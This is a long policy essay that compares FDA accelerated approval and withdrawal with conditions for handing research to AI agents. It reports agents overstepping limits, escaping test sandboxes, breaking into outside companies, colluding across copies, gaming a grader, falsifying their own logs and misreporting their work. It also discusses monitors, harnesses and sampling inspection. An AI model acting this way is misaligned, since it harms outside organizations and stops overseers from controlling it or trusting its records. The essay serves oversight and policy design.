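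The possibility that a hidden subgroup benefits is therefore a good reason to run another trial, but not a strong one to keep selling the drug to everyone meanwhile. The FDA's treatment of Iressa suggests a compromise, in which existing patients who seem to benefit can continue and new patients get the drug only in trials. Existing patients then don't lose the drug suddenly, and trial recruitment isn't undermined. This compromise is less suitable for a drug like Tazverik, which may do harm with each extra month of treatment.

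### Who bears the harm

Patients keep taking a drug while its sponsor and the FDA argue over withdrawing it. Hayes reports on a study of three cancer drugs that lost approvals after negative trials. Between approval and withdrawal, more than a quarter of patients with the relevant cancers received one of the drugs instead of standard care. Those patients risked side effects and may have missed a better treatment.

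Doctors sometimes cut back on a drug before the FDA withdraws its approval. *Study finds use of cancer medications declines after withdrawal of accelerated approval* (Craven, 2025) describes research on drugs that lost approval for one use but stayed on sale for another. Use fell after the negative trial result. This reduces the harm from a slow withdrawal if the sponsor publishes the result promptly and doctors notice it.

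Patients also pay part of the price of a drug that did not help them. In *Redressing the Harm of Accelerated Approval*, a 2025 law review article, Karas calls such drugs "toxic placebos" and says the people who took them usually have no redress. Karas argues that the risk is largely invisible to patients, contrary to the standard reply that they knowingly accepted it, because few understand that approval can rest on an unproven surrogate.

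Karas proposes a fund modelled on the US programme that compensates people injured by vaccines. It would cover patients' spending on a withdrawn drug, injuries from it, lost wages and wrongful death. The money would come from the fees companies already pay the FDA and from compulsory contributions by sponsors of withdrawn drugs. Charging only those sponsors could give them another reason to resist withdrawal, unless the charge grew with each month the drug stayed on sale after a failed trial.

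Compensation would not reach everyone who was put at risk. One study had linked Makena's active ingredient to cancer in people exposed to it before birth, although the FDA's drug centre acknowledged that the study had limitations. If the link is real, some of the people harmed were not yet born when their mothers accepted the drug, and they may not learn why they fell ill.

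## Who enforces the conditions

Makena stayed on sale for four years after its second trial failed, so a sponsor's agreement to prove later that its drug works means little unless somebody can enforce it. AI developers have also promised to test their systems further and to hold back if their safeguards are inadequate, but in most cases nobody outside the company can enforce those promises.

### Where the FDA's power comes from

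Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, use "approval regulation" to mean the FDA's combination of required testing and a veto over sales. The two powers strengthen each other. Companies follow the FDA's detailed rules for trials because they need the results to win approval, and the FDA can judge a drug well because it sees the trials at roughly the same time as the company. Companies also test more than they otherwise would, because the FDA usually wants stronger evidence than they would need to convince themselves.

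The FDA also has leverage over companies that plan to submit more drugs for approval. Patents make new drugs more profitable than old ones, so even a rich company wants the agency to trust it and to review its next application quickly.

The strength of this hold depends on how many drugs the company has in development. Take a drug that earns $25 million a month and has an even chance of failing its confirmatory trial. If the sponsor stretches the trial by a year, a failed drug earns a year of extra sales, and the average gain is:

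0.5 × 12 × $25 million = $150 million

Suppose that the FDA trusts the sponsor less as a result, and each of its later drugs reaches the market two months late. If those drugs would also earn $25 million a month, each delay costs $50 million. Stretching the trial would then lose money for a company with four drugs in development but make money for a company with two. A company with nothing else in development has almost no reason to finish the trial quickly.

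The FDA also has less power once a drug is on sale. *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), from the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, places the peak of the agency's power just before a product enters the market. Afterwards the agency can still order recalls and withdraw approvals, but it is less able to act and has a poorer record of doing so. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of the drugs the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later sponsors had completed 26 of the 85 further studies required of them and had submitted another 8 for review.

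### The Inspector General's review

The FDA can also weaken its own conditions by approving a drug on poor evidence. After the dispute over aducanumab, the Office of Inspector General at the Department of Health and Human Services checked whether similar problems had affected other accelerated approvals. Its report, *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (2025), covers 24 of the 278 drugs that the FDA's drug centre had approved this way by the end of 2021. The inspectors found problems with three of the 24.

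| Drug | Analyses outside the sponsor's original plan | Objections from reviewers or advisers | Meetings apparently missing from the file | Status in January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aducanumab | Yes | Yes | Yes | Off the market |
| Eteplirsen | Yes | Yes | No | On sale, with its confirmatory trial delayed |
| Makena | No | Yes | No | Off the market |

The inspectors chose ten of the 24 drugs because people they interviewed had raised concerns about them, and picked the other 14 at random. They did not judge whether the FDA's decisions were correct. Three in 24 is therefore not an estimate of how often the pathway goes wrong, but the inspectors found a consistent process for the other 21 drugs, which suggests that the FDA usually follows its own practices.

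FDA staff drew three different conclusions about aducanumab from the same evidence. The statistical reviewers opposed any approval because the trials were designed to test memory and daily functioning, not the removal of amyloid. Two other groups wanted regular approval. Senior officials settled on accelerated approval, partly because patients had few alternatives. The official file documents five meetings between the FDA and Biogen from July 2019 to July 2020, but congressional investigators counted at least 40 in the same period.

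Of the 24 drugs, only eteplirsen caused a formal dispute within the FDA. The agency's review team opposed approval because dystrophin had barely risen, and the outside advisers voted 8 to 6 that the evidence was insufficient. Three of the six who supported the drug represented patients or consumers. The director of the drug centre overruled the reviewers, arguing that the disease was fatal and had no available treatment, and that without approval the sponsor would lack the money to keep studying this kind of drug. The head of the office that had led the review formally challenged the approval, but the commissioner upheld the approval.

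That decision affected later ones. Between 2019 and 2021 the FDA gave accelerated approval to three more drugs for the same disease, based on similar effects on dystrophin. It approved one of them only after the sponsor won an appeal. A reviewer of another drug doubted that it met the "reasonably likely" standard but felt bound by the earlier approvals. Sarepta's confirmatory trial of two of these drugs later found no significant benefit. A company that excuses one AI agent from an independent check can expect the team behind the next agent to ask for the same exemption.

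The 2022 law that strengthened the FDA's powers also created a council of senior officials to keep accelerated approvals consistent. HHS OIG recommended that the FDA define which applications must go to the council and keep better records of its meetings with sponsors. The FDA accepted only the recommendation about records. On 18 May 2026 HHS OIG closed the recommendation about the council, although the FDA had not carried it out, so the agency still has no fixed rule for when a doubtful application must go to the council.

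### Political pressure since 2025

The FDA faced political pressure over COVID-19 treatments in 2020, and complaints about such pressure grew under Marty Makary, who led the agency for 13 months until he resigned in May 2026. CBS News' *FDA blocked melanoma drug as confusion reigned under Makary*, an article by KFF Health News, reports that senior officials blocked or advanced some drug approvals and policies at the behest of President Trump or the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., and ignored the advice of the agency's professionals. Vinay Prasad, who held several senior posts, repeatedly stepped into decisions that lower-ranking staff normally make. Makary and Prasad did not respond to the newsroom's requests for comment.

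The dispute over one melanoma treatment shows how hard it is to tell political decisions from scientific ones. RP1 is a modified herpes virus that doctors inject into tumours. Its maker, Replimune, tested it with the immunotherapy drug Opdivo in patients whose cancer had grown despite treatment with drugs of the same class. The trial had no comparison group, and the FDA rejected the application in July 2025 and again in April 2026. Doctors who had treated patients in the trial were dismayed.

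But oncologists and industry analysts told KFF Health News that there were legitimate concerns about RP1. Replimune had ignored repeated FDA suggestions to change the trial's design, and without a comparison group the agency could not tell how much of the effect came from RP1 and how much from Opdivo. Replimune replied that giving patients Opdivo alone would have been unethical because drugs of that type had stopped helping them. Evan Seigerman, an analyst at BMO Capital Markets, thought the rejection "may have needed to happen" but had become caught up in the wider controversy.

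By August, Makary and Prasad had both left. BioSpace's *Replimune's melanoma drug would have been rejected again* reports that the primary reviewers still wanted to reject RP1, for a third time, because the company had not fixed the problems. BioSpace's *Third time's the charm for Replimune as melanoma drug earns FDA greenlight* reports that they had called the trial data "not interpretable". But the outside advisers had voted 10 to 3 in favour, and a senior official overruled the reviewers. In its announcement, the FDA (2026) reported that 24% of the 91 patients evaluated had responded, for a median of about 14 months. The confirmatory trial is enrolling patients and should produce its first results in September 2030.

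The reviewers still opposed the drug after the leadership changed, so politics alone cannot explain the earlier rejections. The advisers may have been right to disagree with the reviewers. Shahriar Minokadeh, a doctor with the fatal nerve disease ALS, argued in BioSpace that the melanoma specialists on the panel had corrected errors in the reviewers' analysis. But Replimune won approval on a trial that the FDA had twice found inadequate, and other sponsors may conclude that they can wait for new leadership instead of running a better trial.

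The FDA still has no permanent commissioner. *White House pulls FDA chief nominee Heidi Overton before hearing, Axios says* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the White House withdrew Overton's nomination in November 2026 because she lacked support in the Senate. Kyle Diamantas, a lawyer who used to run the FDA's food centre, is leading the agency for now. Analysts did not expect the withdrawal to disrupt the agency's work (Gardner, 2026, *White House pulls nomination for FDA nominee Overton*).

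### Medicare as a second gate

FDA approval lets a company sell a drug, but few patients can afford an expensive drug unless an insurer pays. For Alzheimer's disease, the most important insurer is Medicare, the federal programme for older people. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, began its own review after the FDA approved aducanumab. CMS states in its *National Coverage Analysis (NCA) Tracking Sheet* that it does not consider a treatment's cost in such reviews, so aducanumab's price of $56,000 a year should have played no part.

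The decision CMS announced on 7 April 2022 applied to every antibody that targets amyloid, and it linked coverage to the strength of the evidence. If a drug had only accelerated approval, Medicare would pay for it only in a randomized controlled trial. If the FDA had approved a drug because of a direct measure of clinical benefit, Medicare would also pay for it in approved studies that compared patients over time, according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *CMS Finalizes Narrow Aduhelm Medicare Coverage*. CMS wanted to know, among other things, whether the benefits outweighed the harms for Medicare patients in general, who may be older and sicker than people in trials. Alzforum, a news site for Alzheimer's researchers, reported that CMS promised to reconsider quickly once sponsors had new data.

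Biogen protested that the decision "effectively denies all Medicare beneficiaries access" to aducanumab. This was nearly true for patients who could not join a trial. Yet the policy also removed the usual reward for delaying a confirmatory trial, because a sponsor could not earn much from Medicare until it had shown a benefit. Lecanemab received accelerated approval in January 2023 and regular approval later that year, but the policy was not the cause, since the drug's large trial was already under way when CMS made its decision.

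Medicare could refuse to pay for an unproven drug, but it could not make Biogen finish the confirmatory trial, which the company abandoned in 2024. Medicare also seldom restricts payment so forcefully. HHS OIG found that Medicare and Medicaid, the programme for people with low incomes, spent more than $18 billion between 2018 and 2021 on accelerated approval drugs whose confirmatory trials were overdue.

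AI Now describes insurers and doctors as a second line of defence when the FDA has not been strict enough, and says the equivalents for AI are much less developed. A business insurer could refuse to cover losses caused by an AI agent until independent reviewers had examined it, or a large customer could refuse to buy the agent. Neither would have any influence if a developer used the agent only for its own research.

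### The debate over an FDA for AI

In 2023 the psychologist Gary Marcus urged Congress to create an "FDA-like regulatory regime" for AI, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed an agency that would license the most capable systems. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, later revived the idea, saying the Trump administration was considering allowing advanced models to be released only once they were proven safe, "just like an FDA drug". The White House chief of staff soon played down his remark.

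Carpenter and Ezell think the FDA's system would currently fit advanced AI badly. A drug is a fixed molecule, and regulators can pool the experience of thousands of patients who took it. Developers can change an AI model after its release by retraining it or connecting it to new tools, so it is unclear when a changed model needs a new approval or how far old test results still apply. Even an unreleased model could be dangerous, because thieves could copy and use it, whereas a failed drug does no harm if nobody takes it.

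AI is also harder to test than drugs. Regulators know most of the ways a drug can do harm, such as damaging the liver, and can estimate how often each happens, but people may not have thought of the worst outcomes of AI. Carpenter and Ezell compare safety tests of AI models to the stress tests that financial regulators ran before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

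The last difficulty is making companies comply. In 2022 US government agencies employed over 60,000 bank examiners, and nothing similar exists for AI. Small or foreign developers might avoid the rules, though training a leading model takes so much computing power that large projects could be easier to detect.

Carpenter and Ezell do not treat these problems as permanent. Under a 1906 law, the federal government could act against most drugs only after they were on sale. Congress required review before sale in the 1930s and proof of effectiveness in 1962, partly in response to crises. But they recognise that learning by experience may be too slow for AI, because a catastrophe might leave nobody able to correct the mistake. Carpenter suggested in an earlier draft, *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2024), that much of AI regulation might consist of "labs and models monitoring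 one another". A regulator that relied on a model for monitoring would need independent evidence that the model's verdicts were accurate, just as a developer would.

AI Now makes the best case for borrowing from the FDA, although it neither endorses nor rejects a new agency for AI. It argues that approval rules both stop bad products and force companies to produce knowledge. Much of what the public knows about how drugs work exists because companies needed evidence to enter the market. Fines cannot have the same effect if a rich company can treat them as a routine expense. AI Now would also make developers prove that their products work, since nobody can weigh an AI system's risks against unmeasured benefits. It thinks the approach suits particular uses of AI better than the general models behind them, whose possible harms may be impossible to list in advance.

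Opponents point to the harm that slow approval has already done. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, from the newsletter Out of Control, gives the example of propranolol, a beta blocker used to treat heart conditions. The FDA approved it in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and did not approve it for high blood pressure until 1978. The newsletter cites estimates of thousands of deaths a year from such delays. It argues that officials tend to be too cautious because they are blamed when a drug causes harm but not when people die waiting for one. It also argues that requiring a licence to release AI systems that produce speech could violate the US Constitution.

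The argument that drug-style approval would be too slow for AI is weaker than it looks. Out of Control contrasts the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug with the 10 to 15 months for which an AI model stays current. But the drug figure runs from discovery to approval and includes years of laboratory work, so most of that time is not FDA review. Accelerated approval also exists to shorten the wait. A similar rule for AI could let companies release agents early if independent tests were already running, though it would have to avoid the missed deadlines that have been a persistent problem with accelerated approval for drugs.

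The objection about large companies is harder to answer. Big firms can pay lawyers and survive a delay, while start-ups and university laboratories often cannot. AI Now agrees that the FDA's rules have limited competition. Carpenter and Ezell add that approval rules may work best when an industry has few companies, because regulators can keep track of them all. The market concentration that critics object to might therefore make a regulator's job easier.

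### Who can hold an AI developer to its promises

The FDA can keep a drug off the market until it approves the evidence, but in late 2026 no US agency has that power over AI models. The table compares accelerated approval with the rules and promises that apply to AI.

| Rule or promise | Who can enforce it | Approval needed before release? | What happens if a company breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
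| Accelerated approval of drugs | The FDA | Yes | It can lose the approval |
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | The European Commission | No | It faces fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's frontier AI law | The state's attorney general | No | It faces penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
| White House accord | Nobody | No | It faces no legal penalty |

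A developer's own promises are the easiest to change. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used to pledge that it would pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It dropped that pledge when it rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, and now commits to pausing only if it has a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). A drug sponsor might also fear being overtaken by a less careful rival, but it could not cancel its own confirmatory trial requirement.

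In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators should work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported. Such evaluators could see tests and internal uses that a company might not publish, so their view would be closer to the one the FDA has of a clinical trial. They would not have the FDA's veto, and a company that had let them in voluntarily could presumably ask them to leave.

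On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee. NDTV Profit reports that Trump called it "morally binding" but that it has no legal force. An auditor could find that a company had broken its promises, but the finding would carry no penalty.

The European Union has stronger powers. Under its AI Act, companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, ask companies to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine those that refuse. A fine of 3% of annual turnover is about 11 days of sales. The EU has postponed the Act's separate rules for high-risk uses of AI until December 2027 and August 2028,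 according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, explain how they use outside assessors, and follow the plan. This turns a company's own promise into a legal duty, but the company can change its plan if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million, which is only about 26 minutes of revenue for a company with $20 billion in annual sales. New York's RAISE Act, which also covers advanced AI models, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

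Rules that apply when a company sells a product could miss the most important handoffs, because a developer that lets AI agents run its own research may not be selling those agents to anyone. California's law covers some of this by requiring large developers to summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Carpenter and Ezell ask whether regulators should go further and require approval before a company starts a large training run or makes certain changes to an already trained model.

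## A conditional handoff for AI agents

A company that lets AI agents run its own research may not need a regulator's permission, so it would often have to set the conditions of the handoff itself. The medical pathways suggest seven conditions worth borrowing. No published source appears to turn these conditions into a procedure for AI agents, so the pairings and the example here are inferences from the medical record.

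In the invented example, a company has a queue of alignment research, or work on making AI systems do what people want. A typical task is finding out whether a new training method removes a hidden bad habit from a small test model. Human researchers have done these tasks with AI help and checked everything. A predictor now estimates a 95% chance that agents would do the work safely on their own, and the company wants to stop checking. Greenblatt, in the post for Redwood Research, calls this arrangement task-by-task deference and expects it to be important well before anyone hands all work over to AI.

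### What agents did in 2026

Several AI companies learned in 2026 that agents under test had reached systems outside the test. The largest case came to light in July, and Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe it from later investigations. Agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation left their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 joined the attack. They had found a shortcut to the test answers and expected the automated grader to inspect their records and reject those answers. They attacked mainly to learn how the grader worked, though it actually checked only the answers.

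Anthropic then reviewed 141,000 of its own evaluation runs and found that its Claude models had broken into three organizations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Meta and Google later disclosed similar break-ins. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent tried to get harmful code into a real public software project and invented people to vouch for the code.

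Most of these cases come from tests in which somebody had asked the agents to attack something, so they are weak evidence of how often agents misbehave in ordinary work. Lu and Bengio add an everyday case that ABC News reported in Australia. A man asked an agent whether it could move him up the waiting list for a gym class, and it cancelled another customer's place.

The companies responded by slowing down. OpenAI paused its frontier training in August (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). On 20 September another of its research models gained limited internet access during training, and the company again stopped training its most capable models, resuming on 1 October after tightening security (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*). In late September it also shelved the planned October release of a different model, GPT-6.1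 Astra, after internal tests found that the model tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission for and did not always report accurately what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first large stage of training, for its next model from November to January at the earliest. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Amodei called the decision proactive and not a response to an incident. The company is also reworking the environments in which its models learn from rewards, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). These pauses are good evidence that AI companies can stop when something worries them, but each company decided for itself when to stop and when to restart.

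### A named need with an expiry date

An emergency use authorization depends on a declared emergency and lapses when the declaration ends. The weakness is that the declaration doesn't need an end date at the start, so it can last for years.

A company could do better by writing down why it needs to skip the checks and when its permission to do so ends. In the example, the need might be a backlog of 2,000 tasks that the researchers cannot finish before the next large training run. The permission would end after eight months unless the company renewed it based on new evidence, and a lack of complaints would not count as evidence.

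A need that never ends would defeat this condition. Anthropic writes in *When AI builds itself* that it delegates a growing share of AI development to AI systems and that this speeds up its work. Every company wants to work faster, and that wish has no natural end. The need is also weak if it comes from the company's own timetable. The training run in the example could start later, as Anthropic's did. A rival's progress is a better reason, but the company would have to show that unchecked agents would help it deal with the rival and that it could not hire or borrow more researchers instead.

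### A stated standard for the verdict

In June 2020, the FDA told vaccine makers what result it expected, five months before any of them had results. But with aducanumab, it turned to plaque as a surrogate after the trials had given conflicting results on clinical benefit.

For AI agents, the equivalent is to fix the claim before the predictor assesses it. Engineers in dangerous industries have long written safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The company in the example could write that agents' unchecked reports will contain a serious error at most five percentage points more often than the researchers' checked reports, if reviewers inspect one report in ten. It could then require a predicted probability of at least 95% for that claim.

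The guardrail that Bengio and colleagues describe may also withhold the predictor's answer. If it does, the safe default for a handoff is to keep checking the agent's work. A company in a hurry might instead treat the missing answer as a technical fault and rephrase the question until it gets a number.

The company could defeat the standard by rephrasing its questions to the predictor or by tuning the agents until they pass. To guard against both, it could record every question it puts to the predictor and every version of the agents it submits, and give the full record to the outside reviewers. A pass would be weaker evidence if it came after twenty failed attempts.

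OpenAI's decision to pause the release of GPT-6.1 Astra is an encouraging example of a company keeping to a standard. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and on how it reported its work. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model had improved in some areas, and OpenAI had to weigh making it more persistent against preventing unauthorized actions. But if outsiders cannot see where the bar was, they cannot tell whether the next model will face the same one. Greenblatt would ideally make each step up in capability depend on something like a safety case, but he thinks companies are unlikely to have enough time.

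### Limited scope

The FDA can limit an emergency authorization to certain patients, as it did with hydroxychloroquine and convalescent plasma. An agent's scope can be narrower still, because software can block an action, whereas a doctor can prescribe an approved drug for almost anything.

In the example, the agents could run experiments on small test models inside a sealed computer system and write reports. They could not train larger models or change the predictor, the reviewers' tools or the software that records what they do. Nobody would use a report in training a successor until a reviewer had cleared it.

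Lu and Bengio describe controls that could enforce such a limit. A layer of software around the agent, which they call the harness, controls its information, tools, permissions and network connections. Before an important action takes effect, the harness gathers the predictor's estimate and other evidence, such as whether the agent has permission and whether the target is what it appears to be. It can then allow the action, add controls, request a new plan, pass the decision to a person or switch to a safe fallback. Although Bengio leads LawZero, he and Lu would supplement the predictor with "partially independent controls" instead of relying on its estimate alone.

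The 2026 incidents show how such limits fail. In the Anthropic cases, the testers had told the agents that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the machines connected, and the agents treated real systems as part of the exercise. A limit that exists only in the instructions is therefore much weaker than one that blocks the agent, and the block also needs testing. The Straits Times reports that a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems by METR and Redwood Research found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the two organizations had not verified the fixes.

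People can widen the scope too. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait after it trains a model that advances the frontier, during which it will not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety research is exempt, so the wait would not apply to the agents in the example, which do alignment research. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, objects that the company itself draws the line between the two kinds of work. The line is also hard to draw. A training method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably might count as alignment research, but it would also make the model more useful for building the next one.

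### A confirmatory study that starts before the handoff

Recruiting patients for a confirmatory trial is hard once the drug is on sale, so the FDA can now require the trial to be underway before approval. Running a trial is easier for the company in the example because it doesn't have to recruit research tasks, and it can assign them at random from the first day.

The comparison group would be tasks done by human researchers who use AI help and check everything, as they do now. The agents would do the rest. For the first few weeks, people would also check the agents' work, so the study would have some results before the handoff began.

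Outside reviewers would judge the outcome without seeing the predictor's verdict or knowing who did each task. They would count the reports with a serious error, meaning one that would make a model seem safer than it is. Judging this kind of research is often hard, so the reviewers would plant a known flaw in some of the test models and check whether the reports missed it.

Suppose the researchers make a serious error in 10% of tasks, and the agents are in truth no worse. The study should have an 80% chance of ruling out an excess of five percentage points, with the usual 2.5% chance of wrongly passing agents that are five points worse. The number of tasks each group needs is about:

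n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.05² ≈ 565

If the researchers finish ten tasks a week, their half of the study takes more than a year. The agents are faster, so the company could give them ten tasks for each one the researchers do. The researchers would then need to do about 311 tasks and the agents 3,110, and the study would take 31 weeks. More agent tasks would hardly help, because the researchers would have to do at least 282 even if the agents did an unlimited number. The reviewers would also have to judge about 110 reports a week instead of 20.

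The main threat to this study is that managers will abandon the comparison group, because they would be paying people to do slowly what agents seem to do quickly, and the agents' early reports might look excellent. A second weakness is that planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. Greenblatt writes that tests would have to show that good conduct carries over to work that nobody can check well. Even a clean result in the example would cover only the kind of task the reviewers could judge, so extending the handoff to harder work would again rest on a surrogate.

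### Published milestones

The FDA can hold the sponsor of a confirmatory trial to enrolment targets. In the example, the company would announce before the handoff that the researchers would finish 80 tasks by week 8, 160 by week 16 and 311 by week 31. The agents' scope could not grow if the company missed one date, and the handoff would end if it missed two.

This works only if someone outside the company can see its schedule. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining, and that nobody outside will see the new run begin. The company's own documents are the only source for both the plan and the delay. The blog accepts that Anthropic probably did delay something, because the company had described a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. That risk makes a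 prospectus a useful model for conditional handoffs.

Companies also control when bad news comes out. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and announced it on 23 October. In September, Google disclosed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May. KTVU reports that the disclosure followed an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei's admission about Anthropic's long safety reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

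His remedy is to give independent evaluators nearly the same access as employees. In the example, an evaluator with that access could confirm that the lottery was fair, that the comparison group still existed and that the published counts were accurate. The company would have to publish the evaluator's findings, even if they were unfavorable.

### Withdrawal triggers fixed in advance

Makena's owner could delay the drug's withdrawal by proposing new analyses and disputing what the failed trial meant. Setting the triggers for withdrawal before anyone sees a result leaves less to dispute.

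In the example, three results would end the handoff:

- Reviewers confirm that an agent acted outside its scope or falsified a record.
- At any milestone, the agents' rate of serious errors is clearly higher than the researchers'.
- By the expiry date, the study has not ruled out an excess of five points.

The third trigger puts the burden of proof on the company. Without it, a small or unfinished study would let the handoff continue. If any of the three triggers were met, the researchers would take over new tasks, and reviewers would check the previously unchecked reports and anything built on them.

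OpenAI's experience in 2026 is a strong argument for writing the first trigger down. According to Lu and Bengio, in late May an OpenAI team noticed some unauthorized communication between agents, and some internet access. The team did not grasp what this meant, and the evaluations continued until security monitoring prompted a wider investigation on 19 July. A rule that stopped the evaluations at the first unauthorized message could have ended them about seven weeks earlier and might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

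Speed also matters after the alarm. Mint reports that in the September incident, a monitoring system alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. If agents worked 30 times as fast as people, as Greenblatt expects, each copy could do 75 hours of human work in that time. So the first trigger would have to stop the agents automatically, and people would decide afterwards whether to restart them.

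The company could still cancel its own triggers. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes early company policies that set conditions for halting development and deployment but also allowed for later changes. Anthropic has since weakened its pledge to pause. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that keeping control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". He now wants a law that would create such a requirement by letting the authorities halt a model's training or internal use. Until such a law exists, an outside evaluator could at least disclose that a company had ignored a trigger.

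Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was probably easier than ending a handoff would be, because nobody outside OpenAI relied on the model yet. After eight months of unchecked research, the company in the example would have staff, schedules and perhaps investors that depended on the agents.

### People who can still do the work

When the FDA withdraws a drug, doctors can usually go back to the treatment they used before. The approval process doesn't have to preserve their knowledge of older treatments, because other patients still need them. Nothing similar would keep human researchers in practice once agents took over their work.

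The comparison group solves part of this problem, since its members do whole projects. The company would need to keep the group after the study finished, though the group could be smaller. The company could also hold regular drills in which researchers complete a random set of tasks without agents, and compare the results with earlier drills.

Reviewing agents' reports doesn't exercise all the skills that research requires. A reviewer judges a solution that already exists, whereas a researcher has to find the question, plan the experiment and decide what to do when it fails. A reviewer who lost those skills might go on writing sensible comments for years. Teams also lose skills when people leave. A team of 40 that lost a fifth of its members each year and trained nobody new would have about 20 people left after three years.

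Greenblatt's strategy conflicts with this condition in the long run. He suggests people could fill in for agents where the agents are weak, for example by making strategic decisions. But he expects human work to become uncompetitive quickly, and he would move to full deference once the agents were good enough to improve their successors reliably. After that point a withdrawal trigger would be of little use, because nobody could take the work back. A company following this strategy would need much better evidence for that step than for any earlier one.

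### When agents know about the test

Unlike a tablet, an AI agent may behave differently in a trial. Greenblatt distinguishes agents that hide their goals on purpose from agents that respond differently because a test is obvious. Either kind could make behavioural tests misleading, and his strategy relies heavily on them.

The 2026 incidents show that an agent's expectations about a test can distort its behaviour in either direction. OpenAI's agents went to great lengths to satisfy an inspection that did not exist. In one of the Anthropic cases, an older Claude model continued after recognising that its target was probably real, while a newer model in another case stopped when it reached the same conclusion.

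The best reply is to make the study and the real work the same thing. The agents in the example do real research throughout, and they don't know which reports the reviewers will inspect. If reviewers inspect one in ten at random and always recognise sabotage, an agent that sabotages 20 tasks has an 88% chance of being caught:

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

An agent that sabotages only one task has a 10% chance of being caught. Random inspection therefore works well against repeated misconduct but poorly against a single well-chosen act. It also has to continue after the study ends, or an agent could wait until then to misbehave.

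A company can reset an agent and give it the same task again with one detail changed, which a doctor cannot do with a patient. The company could run each task with and without hints that the work was a test, thousands of times if necessary, and measure the difference in the agent's behavior. A large difference would be a reason to discard the other test results, but a small one would be weaker evidence in their favor, because the agent might have noticed a cue that the researchers left in both versions.

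### Copies that fail together

The sample sizes in the example assume that each task is a separate piece of evidence. Patients differ in age, genes and habits, but copies of an agent share one model, so anything that trips one copy tends to trip the others. Statisticians have a standard correction for this. If n results have an average correlation of ρ, they are worth only as much as this number of independent ones:

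effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of just 0.05, the agents' 3,110 tasks are worth about 20 independent ones. More tasks would not help, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 20. The study could then rule out only an excess of about 19 points instead of five. The company could reduce the correlation by spreading the tasks over different weeks, tools and kinds of problem, or by using agents built on different models.

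The agents in the Hugging Face case also shared discoveries and divided up work, and some risked failing their own tests to gather information for the group. One agent justified its action with the words "Peers doing it. We should continue." A clinical trial assumes that one patient's treatment does not affect another patient's result. In the example, agents that left notes for one another could break that assumption, and a single bad idea could lead to hundreds of bad reports. The company would therefore have to keep the copies apart and treat any contact between them as a breach of scope.

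### Agents that affect the evidence

The greatest advantage of studying agents is having full logs of what they did. The FDA had outcome data for very few of the patients who received hydroxychloroquine from the stockpile. Anthropic, by contrast, could review its records and find break-ins that nobody had noticed at the time. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organizations of unauthorized activity by its agents since it began reviewing its records.

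But unlike a tumour, an agent can interfere with its own records. Lu and Bengio report that OpenAI's agents developed ways to make a record show one action when they had taken another, and that about 7% of the agents examined had tried this on a small scale. The investigators discovered it, so the records were still useful, but nobody can be sure how much a more capable agent would have hidden.

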